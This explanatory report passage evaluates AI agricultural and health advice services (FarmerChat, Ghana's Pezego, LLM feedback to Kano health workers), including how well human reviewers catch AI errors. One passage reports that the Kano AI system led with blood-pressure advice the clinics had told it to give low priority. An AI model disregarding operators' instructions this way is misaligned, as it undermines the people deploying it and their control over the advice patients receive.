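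Contradictions are a more direct measure of danger. On 200 pesticide questions, about three answers from the complete fine-tuned system contradicted an expert fact, compared with about six from the ordinary models. That difference could easily be due to chance. Agronomists who compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred the fine-tuned one in 203 of 308 cases, though they could not call a tie.

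The study did not test fine-tuning in the field or compare it with document retrieval, which FarmerChat already used. GPT-4o mini is several generations old, and a current model might know more of these facts without fine-tuning. It would still need a source for pesticide approvals, which can change within a year or two.

### Questions that need someone in the field

The fine-tuned model did best on irrigation, with an average F1 of 61%, and worst on when to harvest, with an average of 45% and only 23% for vegetables. Irrigation advice in Bihar follows fairly standard rules, while the right harvest date depends on the variety, the weather and the market. More expert facts might help, but someone still has to look at the crop to judge when to harvest it.

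A Kenyan farmer in the 60 Decibels survey asked why his ripe coffee berries had yellow spots. FarmerChat suggested inspecting the plants for pests such as the coffee berry borer or diseases such as leaf rust. It also mentioned a shortage of nitrogen or magnesium, and poor drainage. All of these may be worth considering, but they call for different treatments. The farmer bought and applied lime, fertiliser and a "booster". An officer standing beside the plant might have ruled out most of the causes and saved him some of the money.

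Photographs can show some of what an officer would see, but nine of the 47 users who reported problems with the app mentioned its image recognition. One woman said she received no reply when she sent a picture of the insects on her coffee.

Other missing information can be collected without a visit. Pethe describes a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm and recommends a spray she can't afford. The app could have asked about her budget before recommending anything. Collis and colleagues list the ability to ask such questions as an improvement these services need.

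### What users report

60 Decibels, a research company that surveys customers by phone, interviewed FarmerChat users in Kenya in July and August 2025. Collis and colleagues report that it also surveyed users of the five AIEP services. Both surveys use the Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending a service at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below.

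| | FarmerChat in Kenya | Five AIEP services |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 450 | Over 800 |
| Women | 28% | 38% |
| University, polytechnic or other higher education | 51% | 30% |
| Net Promoter Score | 63 | 60 on average |
| Found at least some information hard to understand | 36% | 33% |
| Reasons for not applying advice | 19% cited money, 7% missing supplies | 50% cited money or missing inputs |

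Satisfaction is high compared with the company's average of 35 for farm information services in East Africa. But a third of users had trouble understanding the advice, even though both groups were unusually well educated. The proportion would probably be higher among the farmers with little schooling whom AIEP set out to reach. FarmerChat's users also preferred typing, with 80% naming text search as one of the most useful features and only 19% naming voice search.

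The last row suggests that money is a greater obstacle for the wider group. Among the FarmerChat users who had not applied any advice in the past month, 71% said they planned to do so later. Some may have been waiting for the right season, and others may have been being polite. Half of the AIEP users who hadn't applied the advice cited an obstacle that better information alone wouldn't remove.

### What satisfaction cannot show

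Only 19% of the people 60 Decibels tried to interview about FarmerChat took part. If satisfied users were more willing to spend 40 minutes on the phone, the results would look too good. The 67% of respondents who gave the app a 9 or 10 make up about 13% of the sample, and the views of the 81% who didn't take part are unknown.

Users may also be poor judges of whether advice is correct. In the survey, 82% called FarmerChat's recommendations very trustworthy, but 61% said that all or most of the information was new to them. Until a farmer tries new advice, she can judge it by little more than whether it is clear and plausible. Confidence also differed little between farmers who had applied the advice and those who had not. Among those who had applied all of it, 85% felt much more confident about their decisions, compared with 79% of those who had applied none.

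The survey also has no comparison group, so some of the 78% of users who say the app gave them a much better season may be giving it credit for the effects of good rain. One man asked how many meals a day a dairy cow needs, and the app recommended at least two or three balanced meals. He reported increasing the cow's daily feed from 50 to 70 kilograms and getting four more litres of milk. The extra feed may well explain the extra milk, but the published part of the answer doesn't recommend increasing the amount of feed.

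60 Decibels dealt with part of this problem by obtaining records of users' recent questions and the app's answers. Interviewers saw only the questions and asked farmers what they had done as a result. Analysts later compared the replies with the app's advice. About two-thirds of farmers said they had acted on an answer. Of these, 39% described something that fully matched the advice, 41% described a partial match and 20% described something else. About a quarter of all the users interviewed therefore described a full match, while 70% had said they applied some advice in the past month.

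This is better evidence of what farmers do with advice than a yes-or-no answer, but it doesn't measure whether the advice was right. Wu would have counted as a full match when he sprayed his sesame, even though the advice he followed was wrong.

### The Kenya trial

A randomised trial now under way should show whether access to FarmerChat improves farming. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered it in October 2025. It covers 600 villages in Nakuru County, with a planned sample of 3,000, or about five per village. The researchers randomly divided the villages into four equal groups:

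| | No video | Video |
|---|---|---|
| No FarmerChat | 150 villages | 150 villages |
| FarmerChat | 150 villages | 150 villages |

In the FarmerChat villages, staff help households install the app and advise them on how to phrase questions. The video features a local farmer and is meant to raise viewers' ambitions and encourage them to try new things. This design lets the researchers compare 300 villages that have the app with 300 that don't, and test whether the app works better when farmers have seen the video.

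The trial's main outcomes are farmers' use of extension, their knowledge and adoption of good practices, and their ability to make decisions. Secondary outcomes include productivity, income, consumption and food security. The trial covers two growing seasons and ends on 31 March 2027. It has no published results yet.

A useful app may still have a small average effect because some households will hardly use it. If 30% of households use the app and their yields rise by 10%, the average yield across all households rises by only 3%. As in the earlier trials of digital advice, a gain that small could easily go unnoticed, but a gain in knowledge or adoption should be easier to detect.

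The trial can't show what a human check adds, because no group of villages receives AI answers that an officer has reviewed. The Ethiopian trial comes closer by testing whether officers' encouragement increases the benefit, but it doesn't test the effect of having officers check the answers.

Smaller studies are looking at how people use the app. IFPRI (2025) announced user testing with Digital Green in India and Kenya, in which researchers watch farmers and extension agents use FarmerChat in the field. Agronomists also review its answers for accuracy and for whether farmers could afford to follow them. The testing was still under way in July 2026, according to IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026). Early observations reported in Rural 21 suggest that farmers trust the advice more when it agrees with their own experience and what advisers have told them. They might therefore reject bad advice,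 but also good advice that is unfamiliar.

### Direct access or a worker in between

Direct access makes advice available to people whom extension officers rarely reach. In the FarmerChat survey, 83% of users had never had access to a similar service, and 87% said they could not easily find a good alternative. One lead farmer told Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues that officers were often unavailable or didn't answer the phone. A chatbot also offers some privacy, and users said they liked asking it many questions, which they had hesitated to do with a human adviser.

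Women who use FarmerChat like it more than men do. Their Net Promoter Score was 75, compared with 57 for men, and 90% of women found its advice very trustworthy, compared with 79% of men. But 58% of women found all of the information easy to understand, compared with 66% of men. Trusting advice more while understanding it less is risky if the advice is wrong.

The women's satisfaction was also partly due to human help. Training sessions, some of them for women only, introduced 42% of the women to FarmerChat but only 15% of the men. Men were more likely to have found it through social media (32%, compared with 6% of the women). In 2024, when extension agents and lead farmers played a larger part, 46% of Kenyan users were women. A year later, women made up 28% of the survey sample. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the service had spread to more counties and some women may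 not have answered the phone. But an app that spreads mainly through social media could easily reach fewer women than one that spreads through training.

Workers can also bring the advice to people who have no smartphone or can't pay for mobile data. Nearly all the agents and lead farmers in the 2024 study had smartphones, while some older farmers and women did not. Some lead farmers tried the advice on their own land before recommending it, which could protect others from bad advice much as a test strip would have protected Wu. *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, a case study of FarmerChat, says that the app improves access but that farmers tend to learn from it individually, whereas a group meeting lets them compare what they have seen in their own fields.

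These workers may not be good at checking the app's answers, because they found FarmerChat most useful for questions they couldn't answer themselves, where they are least able to spot a mistake. One lead farmer said the answers were "100% correct". Another used the app to treat her cow for lumpy skin disease and saved the vet's fee, but nobody with veterinary training had confirmed the diagnosis.

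Approving every answer would take trained officers less time than the number of users suggests, because most users ask very few questions. At five minutes each, 10 million questions would take about 830,000 hours, or about 200 officers working full time since the service began. That is a tiny fraction of India's public extension staff. But the officers would need to know the right crops and languages, and farmers would wait hours for an answer instead of seconds.

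Singh, Ganesh and colleagues recommend the narrower step of flagging uncertain answers and passing them to an expert. The questions FarmerChat can't answer would be a good place to start. If its documents still don't cover a sixth of all questions, as in 2024, answering those would take about 75 officer-years instead of 460. The farmers who ask them currently get no advice from the app, so even a reply the next day would be an improvement.

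## Ghana: extension officers approve AI pest advice

Pezego, a pest-advice app for maize growers in Ghana, sends each new AI draft to an extension officer, who approves or edits it before the farmer receives it. The app reuses approved answers when later farmers report the same problem. Most FarmerChat answers, by contrast, reach farmers before any officer has read them.

Researchers from the University of Sheffield, the University of Ghana and the company Mutus Tech described the system in July 2026 in *Pezego-HITL* (HITL stands for "human in the loop"). According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *SmartPest-Ghana*, they adapted an existing app that identified insects from photographs, with funding from the British agency Innovate UK. Three of the paper's eight authors work for Mutus Tech, so the evaluation is not independent.

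### From a farmer's report to an approved answer

In one of the researchers' examples, a report from Ejura, in the Ashanti Region, describes maize in its late vegetative stage, with three fall armyworm larvae on each plant and rain due within 24 hours.

The farmer sends a photograph through the app and assigns the report to an officer. Image-recognition software names the pest, and the system looks for a stored answer to the same problem. If it finds none, it uses the details of the report to search a database for pesticides registered for that crop and growth stage. A language model drafts advice from these entries and is instructed not to name any other chemical.

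The same model, with different instructions, then checks whether Ghana has registered every pesticide in the draft, whether the dose is safe for the growth stage, and whether the region restricts any ingredient. A draft that breaks a rule goes back for rewriting, while one that passes goes to an officer in the farmer's area. The officer's version goes to the farmer and can then be added to the store.

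The database query helps prevent the kind of mistake that made Wu lose his sesame, because a query for herbicides registered for sesame should leave out any that are not.

These checks don't test whether the software has identified the pest correctly. If it mistakes another caterpillar for fall armyworm, the draft can follow every rule and still recommend treatment for the wrong insect. The drafting model receives the weather forecast, but none of the critic's three rules covers it, so a draft could pass even if it recommends spraying shortly before rain, which can wash a pesticide off. Only the officer is likely to notice either problem, and unless he visits the field, he has only the photograph and his knowledge of the area to go on.

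### How the system decides to reuse an answer

For each new report, the system calculates how well it matches an earlier one:

*s* = 0.6 × structural match + 0.4 × semantic similarity

The structural match measures how well the two locations correspond, and the semantic similarity measures how close the two descriptions of crop damage are in meaning. If the crop, pest or growth stage differs, the system resets *s* to zero. If *s* is at least 0.83, the system sends the stored answer. One passage in the paper implies that officers also see stored answers, but in the workflow the researchers describe, these answers skip both drafting and review.

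Neighbours can meet the threshold even if their descriptions are only moderately similar. If both parts of the score run from 0 to 1, a perfect location match contributes 0.6, so a description similarity of 0.575 is enough to bring the total to 0.83. Suppose one farmer in Ejura reports a few ragged leaves and another reports a field stripped by armyworms. The crop, pest, stage and place all match, and the wording could easily be close enough. The first farmer might not need to spray, but could receive the spraying advice written for the second.

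Software developers call such a store a semantic cache. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed about 210,000 chatbot and search queries through a store that relied on similarity alone. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, 11% of chatbot requests and 34% of search requests got a wrong answer. At 0.99, the rates fell to about 3% for chatbot requests and 1% for search requests, but the store answered only 36% and 11% of them, respectively. Xin and Abouelseoud warn that mistakes in the test data inflate the error rates. Pezego's rates should also be lower, because the reset to zero removes many of the worst matches.

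*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, a 2026 paper, tested such extra conditions on a store of answers about company data. Of its 200 test queries, 146 resembled a stored question but needed a different answer. Matching on similarity alone would have returned the wrong answer for all 146. The extra conditions, such as requiring both questions to concern the same thing, prevented all 146 errors but also rejected 7 of the 54 genuine matches. By the rule of thumb in the Chuzhou example, no failures in 146 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of about 2%.

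Pezego could also use a second model to check each match. Xin and Abouelseoud found that an ordinary checking model improved results on one set of questions and worsened them on another, but that it consistently helped after training on examples from the same set. Officers could label the training examples by marking whether a stored answer fits a new report. Some mistakes would be acceptable, since the training worked with up to about 30% of the examples wrongly labelled.

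### The simulated reports

The researchers tested the software on 1,240 simulated pest reports from two growing seasons. The system answered 739 of them (59.6%) from its store and drafted new answers to the other 501. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored these answers, and no officer reviewed any of them.

An answer counted as compliant only if it met every pesticide rule:

rule compliance = answers that satisfy every rule ÷ all answers

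The researchers also scored the answers for useful content, such as the dose, the dilution and safety instructions, and gave partial credit for incomplete answers. They ran the test with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, and with an open model that can run on a local computer.

| Set-up | Rule compliance, GPT-5.4 nano | Rule compliance, open model | Useful content, GPT-5.4 nano | 95% of answers ready within, GPT-5.4 nano |
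|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 8.4 seconds |
| Document retrieval | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 12.1 seconds |
| Database queries | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 14.8 seconds |
| Automatic critique | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 28.6 seconds |
| Full system with stored answers | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 12.9 seconds |

Replacing document retrieval with database queries brought the largest gain for both models. It helps even a weak model and takes no officer's time. With document retrieval alone, nearly three in ten answers from GPT-5.4 nano still broke a rule. Services that rely on a vetted collection of documents for pesticide advice may have the same problem.

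The final gain, from 0.89 to 0.94, seems to come from reusing stored answers. If the 501 new drafts complied at the earlier rate of 0.89, about 97% of the 739 reused answers must have complied to reach 0.94 overall, leaving roughly 20 that broke a rule. The paper has no information on who approved the stored answers in the simulation, so it is unclear whether this gain reflects officers' work.

These figures don't include the officer's time, and 16 seconds make no difference to a farmer whose draft must wait for an officer. Before Pezego, 70% of the officers in the pilot took 2 to 24 hours to give a farmer a recommendation.

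### What officers changed in 135 drafts

The evidence on human review comes from training sessions, where officers reviewed 135 AI reports. They approved 102 without edits and changed the wording of 14 without altering the advice. The researchers count these 116 reports (85.9%) as accepted. Officers made substantive changes to the other 19 (14.1%). With so few reports, the true rate of substantive changes could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 21%.

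| Type of change | Reports, out of 19 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide choice and dose | 16 | Local brand names; 30–40 ml per knapsack sprayer |
| Safety | 9 | Protective clothing; when to re-enter the field; keeping spray away from water |
| Scouting and cultivation | 9 | Walking the field in a Z pattern; checking in the morning or evening; weeding |

Officers made more than one type of change to some reports. They rewrote about 38% of the words in the average edited report.

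Most of these are examples of adaptation. Adding a brand name makes correct advice usable, because a farmer who knows only the active ingredient may not recognise the product on the shelf. *Risk reduction of Highly Hazardous Pesticides in Ghana* (Ter Horst, Edmund and van der Valk, 2023) reports that Ghana had 932 registered pesticide products in December 2021. Its percentages imply about 230 active ingredients, or about four products for each. An officer who knows which of those products the local shop sells has information that the AI system lacks.

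The researchers also mention corrections to the choice of chemical and the application rate, but they don't report how many of the 19 original drafts would have harmed a crop or a person. The reports therefore show that officers can adapt a draft, but provide little evidence of whether they can catch a dangerous one.

### Why acceptance is not accuracy

The researchers treat the officers' decisions as the standard of truth because the officers are certified professionals. If an officer approved a wrong draft, it counted as a correct one. Using the earlier symbols, with *e* for the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* for the share of those that officers catch and *r* for the share of correct drafts that they change needlessly:

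share of drafts changed = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

Assuming officers never change a correct draft, the 14.1% means that 14% of drafts were wrong if officers caught every error, 28% if they caught half, and 56% if they caught a quarter. The true error rate could be lower if some of the changes were needless. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell which of these is true.

Studies of diagnosis suggest that officers may not catch everything. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) compared how well people and an app identified symptoms on cassava leaves in East Africa. Extension officers were right 40–58% of the time, compared with 65% for the app and 18–31% for farmers. Training helps, but some of the gain fades. *Sustainable Improvements in Diagnostic Capabilities of Plant Health Practitioners* (Toepfer,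 Niyongere and colleagues, 2023) followed 165 practitioners, who diagnosed 43% of plant health problems correctly before a short course, 63% at the end and 52% several months later.

Neither study involved reviewing AI drafts. Fall armyworm may be easier to recognise than a cassava virus, and officers can judge a dose without diagnosing anything. But an officer who can't identify a pest from a photograph will struggle to notice when the app misidentifies it.

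Planting errors in drafts would directly measure how often reviewers catch them, as Biro and colleagues did with doctors in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 AI replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately. The detection rate was therefore only 25–35%, among people with far more training than most intermediaries. Doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

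Reviewers may do better when they have something to compare the draft with. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper adds that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to think of something not on the page. In pesticide advice, a missing warning about protective clothing would be such an omission.

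### The automatic judge

The researchers also used the 135 reports to test the GPT-5.5 Pro judge. They report that it flagged 16 of the 19 drafts that officers had substantively changed and raised two false alarms. The remaining counts follow from those numbers:

| | Judge flagged | Judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| Officer made a substantive change | 16 | 3 |
| Officer accepted | 2 | 114 |

The judge and the officers therefore agreed on 130 of 135 reports, or 96.3%. The paper gives 91.9%. It also reports a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

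kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With these counts, chance agreement is 76.3%, so kappa should be about 0.84. The published figures would fit if the researchers had counted all 33 edited reports as errors, including the 14 with only minor edits, but that is a guess. At least some of the published figures are wrong, though the discrepancy makes the judge look worse than the counts suggest.

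A more serious problem is that agreement with officers doesn't show that the judge can measure rule compliance. Officers often changed a draft to add a brand name or a scouting tip, but a draft without these can satisfy every pesticide rule. The comparison can also hide errors that the officers missed, because if an officer and the judge both accepted a wrong dose, the table counts that as agreement. Pesticide specialists who did not know which drafts had been changed would provide a better standard, and they could also assess whether the officers' changes were improvements.

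### What officers and farmers reported

The survey's 30 respondents were all or nearly all of the officers the project had trained and equipped in the pilot districts. Twenty-five agreed that being able to edit the AI's plan was important, and 25 said the "Officer Verified" mark gave them confidence that farmers get safe advice. That confidence is justified only to the extent that officers can spot mistakes.

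The paper's discussion says that officers noticed mistakes or mismatches with local guidelines "in nearly half of the cases". This misreads the survey, in which 14 of the 30 officers (46.7%) agreed that they had noticed cases where the AI was wrong. That figure is a share of officers, not of cases, so it would include an officer who had seen only one mistake in fifty reports.

The farmers' survey covered 36 people in the Ashanti Region. Before using Pezego, 24 of them had bought sprays from a local shop without advice, so even an imperfect check might improve on what they did before. An officer's approval made 34 of them trust the advice more, by their own account, but 33 already trusted the app's recommendations. Twenty-two farmed at least six acres (about 2.4 hectares), above the usual two-hectare limit for a smallholder.

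Most farmers said the app had saved crops and money, but the researchers did not measure yields and, as in the FarmerChat survey, had no comparison group. Officers' guesses about the benefit also varied widely. Four thought the app would prevent less than 5% of yield losses, and five thought it would prevent more than half.

### How much officer time reuse could save

An illustrative example shows why developers want to reuse answers. Suppose 1,000 farmers each ask two questions a month and an officer spends five minutes on each answer:

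1,000 × 2 × 5 minutes = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours

That is roughly a full-time job. If the store handles 59.6% of the questions, the officer reviews only 808 answers a month, which takes 67 hours. The five minutes per answer is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since *For the record* reports that clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note in simulations.

The officers in the pilot supported an average of 1,481 farmers each, so the same questions would take 247 hours a month without reuse and 100 hours with it. A few very large figures raise this average, and many officers would have less to do. The reuse rate is also uncertain because it comes from simulated reports, and a new service would start with no stored answers. Reports from real farmers who grow several crops and describe problems in their own words would probably match stored answers less often.

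### How many wrong answers get through

The officer's detection rate determines how many errors remain. In the same example, suppose 10% of AI drafts are wrong, officers never introduce an error into a correct one, and stored answers are wrong as often as other approved answers. The last column also assumes that 2% of reused answers don't fit the new farmer's problem, a rate that the test on company data can't rule out.

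| Errors the officer catches | Wrong new answers | Wrong reused answers | Total | Total with 2% bad matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 119 | 200 | 221 |
| 25% | 61 | 89 | 150 | 172 |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | 100 | 123 |
| 75% | 20 | 30 | 50 | 73 |
| 90% | 8 | 12 | 20 | 44 |

An officer who performs like the doctors in the American study would let through around 150 wrong answers a month. If officers caught 90% of wrong answers, bad matches would more than double the number that still got through, so improving the matching rules would do more good than training officers further.

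If every match is good, reuse doesn't change the expected number of errors in this example, but it makes them more likely to happen together. Suppose 20 farmers report the same problem, the AI makes the same mistake each time, and an officer has an even chance of catching it. If each farmer's answer were reviewed separately, about ten farmers would receive the wrong answer, and the chance that all 20 would is about one in a million. With reuse, either all 20 receive it or none do, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

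With separate reviews, the officer would also almost certainly catch the mistake eventually and could then warn the other farmers. Once a wrong answer is in the store, nobody checks it again unless a farmer complains. The risk is greatest during an outbreak, when many neighbours report the same pest on the same crop within days. In practice, the benefit of separate reviews may be smaller, because an officer who misses an error once may well miss it again.

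### Looking after the store

A second officer could use some of the time that reuse saves to review each answer before it enters the store. In the example, this would take another 67 hours, for a total of about 135, which is still less than reviewing every answer once. If each officer independently catches half of the errors, the second review would cut the wrong reused answers from 60 to 30 and the total from 100 to 70. Delaying the second review until a stored answer is about to be reused for the first time would save more time, because officers would skip it for answers that nobody needs again.

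An Indian eye hospital has tried something similar with CataractBot. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks in which the bot answered questions from 318 cataract patients and their companions. The bot replied at once and marked its answer as unverified, and a doctor or hospital coordinator then confirmed or corrected it. A senior surgeon decided which verified answers to add to the bot's knowledge base.

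The surgeon reviewed 290 answers, rejected 85 and accepted about 100 unchanged. The surgeon edited the rest, mostly to add information but sometimes to remove dates or names that applied to only one patient. An answer that is good enough for one person may therefore need editing before it goes to others. Pezego's officers face the same difficulty when they tailor an answer to one farmer's shop or sprayer.

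The bot's answers improved as the collection grew. Experts judged 66% of them accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 85% in the last four. But the second review did not prevent contradictions. One doctor approved advice that patients wait 10 days before washing their hair, another changed it to two weeks, and the surgeon added the correction without removing the earlier advice. Patients received either answer, or "10–14 days". Sachdeva and colleagues suggest showing the reviewer what the collection already contains, and keeping separate sections for doctors who disagree. Ghanaian officers who prefer different products could introduce the same kind of contradiction.

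Stored advice can also go out of date. Ghana's *Pesticides Control and Management Act* (1996) allowed the regulator to suspend or ban a pesticide, or cancel its registration, at any time. A stored answer could therefore recommend a product that was banned after an officer approved the answer. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (February 2026) notes that operators often find stores of reviewed answers hard to update because every change must pass safety and quality review. Pezego already has a pesticide database, so it could check each stored answer against the current register before sending it. This would take far less time than writing a new draft, and an officer would be needed only if the answer failed the check.

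A registered product can still be dangerous if used carelessly. Ter Horst and colleagues classed 88 of Ghana's 932 registered products as highly hazardous. An answer that recommends one of them could pass the database query and the automatic critic, enter the store after a single hurried approval, and be sent to every neighbour with the same pest. The system could stop reusing answers that recommend any of these 88 products and send every such answer to an officer.

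## Health workers with AI advice in Nigeria, Rwanda and Lesotho

The Pezego evaluation treated the Ghanaian officers' decisions as correct, so it could not show how many bad drafts they approved. A study in Kano, in northern Nigeria, had a stronger standard because physicians examined the same patients as the health workers. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) gave the workers comments on their treatment plans from a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind chatbots. The workers could ignore the comments, so the results show how well they told good advice from bad.

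The health workers in the study were community health extension workers, who train for three years, far longer than the few weeks a lay community health worker gets but less than a physician. In rural Nigeria they may be the main provider at an understaffed public clinic, but the study took place at two private clinics in the city of Kano, where physicians were available.

### How the Kano study worked

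Between January and May 2025, 21 health workers saw 660 patients. The worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a plan with a diagnosis, any tests, and the prescriptions that would follow from the results. An AI system commented on this plan, and the worker could then write a revised plan. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the care. No patient received treatment based on the AI comments, so the study measured the quality of plans and not patients' health.

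The physician rated both of the worker's plans without knowing which one came after the AI comments. Until 25 February, a software error always showed the original plan first, so the researchers used only the ratings from the 491 later visits. Physicians who guessed which plan was revised were right 58% of the time, slightly better than chance, but accounting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

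The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, even if the physician had not ordered them. The tests could therefore reveal cases that everyone had missed.

### Many changes but little improvement

After reading the comments, workers changed the tests in 33% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. They said the comments helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, but the physicians saw much less difference.

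| Physician's judgement | Original plan | Change after AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Contains any error | 64.2% | Down 0.9 points* |
| Could cause short-term harm | 52.4% | Down 1.8 points* |
| Could cause long-term harm | 8.6% | Down 0.9 points* |
| Lacks a diagnosis | 42.6% | No change |
| Lacks a medicine | 38.3% | Down 2.5 points |
| Lacks a care instruction | 41.1% | Down 2.2 points |
| Tests of little clinical use | 8.0 per 100 patients | Up 2.2 per 100 |

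\* Could easily be due to chance.

In 51% of cases, the physicians expected the two plans to do equal harm. In the rest, they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original. Nearly two-thirds of the original plans contained an error, so the comments could have improved many of them.

Of the 79 laboratory tests that came back positive across the three conditions, the workers' original plans had requested 19 and their revised plans requested 20. The comments reduced malaria tests for patients who did not have malaria from 300 to 278, but they increased urinary and anaemia tests for patients without those conditions from 62 to 98. The extra urinary and anaemia tests found only two more cases, although extra tests can still be worthwhile when they cost as little as the urine test, which was 50 cents.

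The revised plans also missed one case of malaria that the original plans would have caught. The AI system had advised the worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the medicine. No check of the AI text would have prevented this error, because the advice was sound.

### Which recommendations the workers followed

The AI system made 3.75 recommendations per patient. The researchers used a newer model, GPT-5, to assess whether following each one would move the worker's plan closer to the physician's. It classed 53% as moving the plan closer, 35% as moving it further away, and the rest as having no clear effect.

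Workers followed about a third of the recommendations. Of those they followed, 58% moved the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% if they had chosen at random. They rejected 66% of the recommendations that would have moved the plan away from the physician's, but they also rejected 63% of those that would have moved it closer, so the 66% does not show that they were good at detecting bad advice.

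The published averages also show how workers treated different kinds of recommendation. The last two columns give, per 100 patients, the number of recommendations that moved a plan closer minus the number that moved it away.

| Subject of recommendation | Followed if it moved the plan closer | Followed if it moved the plan away | Net gain if workers had followed everything | Net gain from what they followed |
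|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% | 6 | 10 |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% | −12 | −4 |
| Care advice | 34% | 11% | 21 | 10 |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% | 51 | 13 |
| All | 37% | 34% | 66 | 30 |

Workers gained more from the prescription recommendations by choosing among them than they would have by accepting them all. They also avoided some of the damage from poor advice on tests. But they ignored most suggestions about the patient's history and examination, such as asking another question or repeating a measurement. These were the most useful recommendations on balance, and only someone with the patient could carry them out.

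This calculation counts every recommendation equally, although a wrong prescription matters more than an unnecessary question. The physicians were also an imperfect standard. Their plans requested only 16 of the 79 tests that came back positive, although they ordered far fewer unnecessary tests than the workers.

The workers flagged an AI error in only 0.5% of visits, but in an exit survey, 10 of 18 said the system sometimes made errors. They had to write an explanation each time they flagged an error, which probably discouraged them. Relying on these reports alone would have made the advice seem almost flawless.

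### Why readers of the notes saw more improvement

Three academic physicians also reviewed the notes of 59 patients, with two rating each case. They could see the treating physician's notes and all the test results but had not met the patients. They saw a clear benefit from the AI comments, but the physicians who had treated these patients did not.

| | Academic reviewers | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
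| Original plans with any error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after AI comments | Down 16 points | Down 4 points* |
| Change in risk of short-term harm | Down 13 points | Down 5 points* |
| Change in risk of long-term harm | Down 8 points | Down 7 points* |

\* Could be due to chance.

The researchers chose these patients because the treating physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The percentages therefore don't describe ordinary visits, but the comparison between the two groups of doctors is still useful. The groups agreed on whether a plan could cause short-term harm barely more often than they would have by chance.

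Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure. The AI comments led workers to pay more attention to it, and the academic reviewers thought this would greatly benefit patients. The treating physicians may have thought that blood pressure treatment would not solve the problem the patient came in with, or that the patient would not keep taking the pills. The reviewers had more training and may have judged the long-term risk better, but the treating physicians had spoken to the patient. Neither group followed the patients to see which judgment was right.

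The clinics had told the AI system to treat hypertension as a low priority and mention it only when there were signs of severe heart disease. In a sample comment published with the study, the system nevertheless began with a patient's blood pressure of 163/107 and warned that the painkiller in her treatment plan could raise it further. If such comments were common, part of the benefit the reviewers saw came from advice the clinics had told the system not to give.

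A more general weakness of reading notes is that they record only what the worker noticed and chose to write down. If she never asks how long a cough has lasted, the note can be consistent and still lead to the wrong diagnosis. An AI system that reads the note can make the plan fit the recorded symptoms better, and a reviewer of the same note will see an improvement, though the treating physician may know that the recorded symptoms were incomplete.

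Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the missing information mattered by generating the AI comments again from the physicians' descriptions of patients instead of the workers'. Advice on laboratory tests improved, with about 10 more good recommendations and 7 fewer bad ones per 100 patients. Missing information was only part of the problem, though, because advice on prescriptions did not clearly improve and the system still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

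### What a newer model might change

The AI system in Kano was the September 2024 version of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model, according to the trial's registration (Abaluck (2025), *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*). That model is now several generations old, and a current one would probably make fewer bad recommendations from the same notes. OpenAI reports that its models' scores on HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions, doubled between GPT-4o and o3, which are both now out of date.

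Better advice would not by itself make workers better at choosing among recommendations. Suppose 90 of every 100 recommendations were good and workers followed good and bad ones at the same rates as in Kano. They would avoid about 7 of the 10 bad recommendations but fail to follow 57 of the 90 good ones. Workers might trust a better model more and follow more of its advice, but then they would also follow more of its remaining mistakes.

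In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that AI support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That conclusion was fair given o1-mini's results, but those results are weaker evidence about a service that would use a current model.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a similar second-opinion tool called AI Consult. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats patients without a doctor present. AI Consult checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. It runs automatically, and the officer can ignore it.

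Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart. She said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The software uses only what officers type, so Njeri had to hear the sound herself with a stethoscope, even if the software led her to look more carefully.

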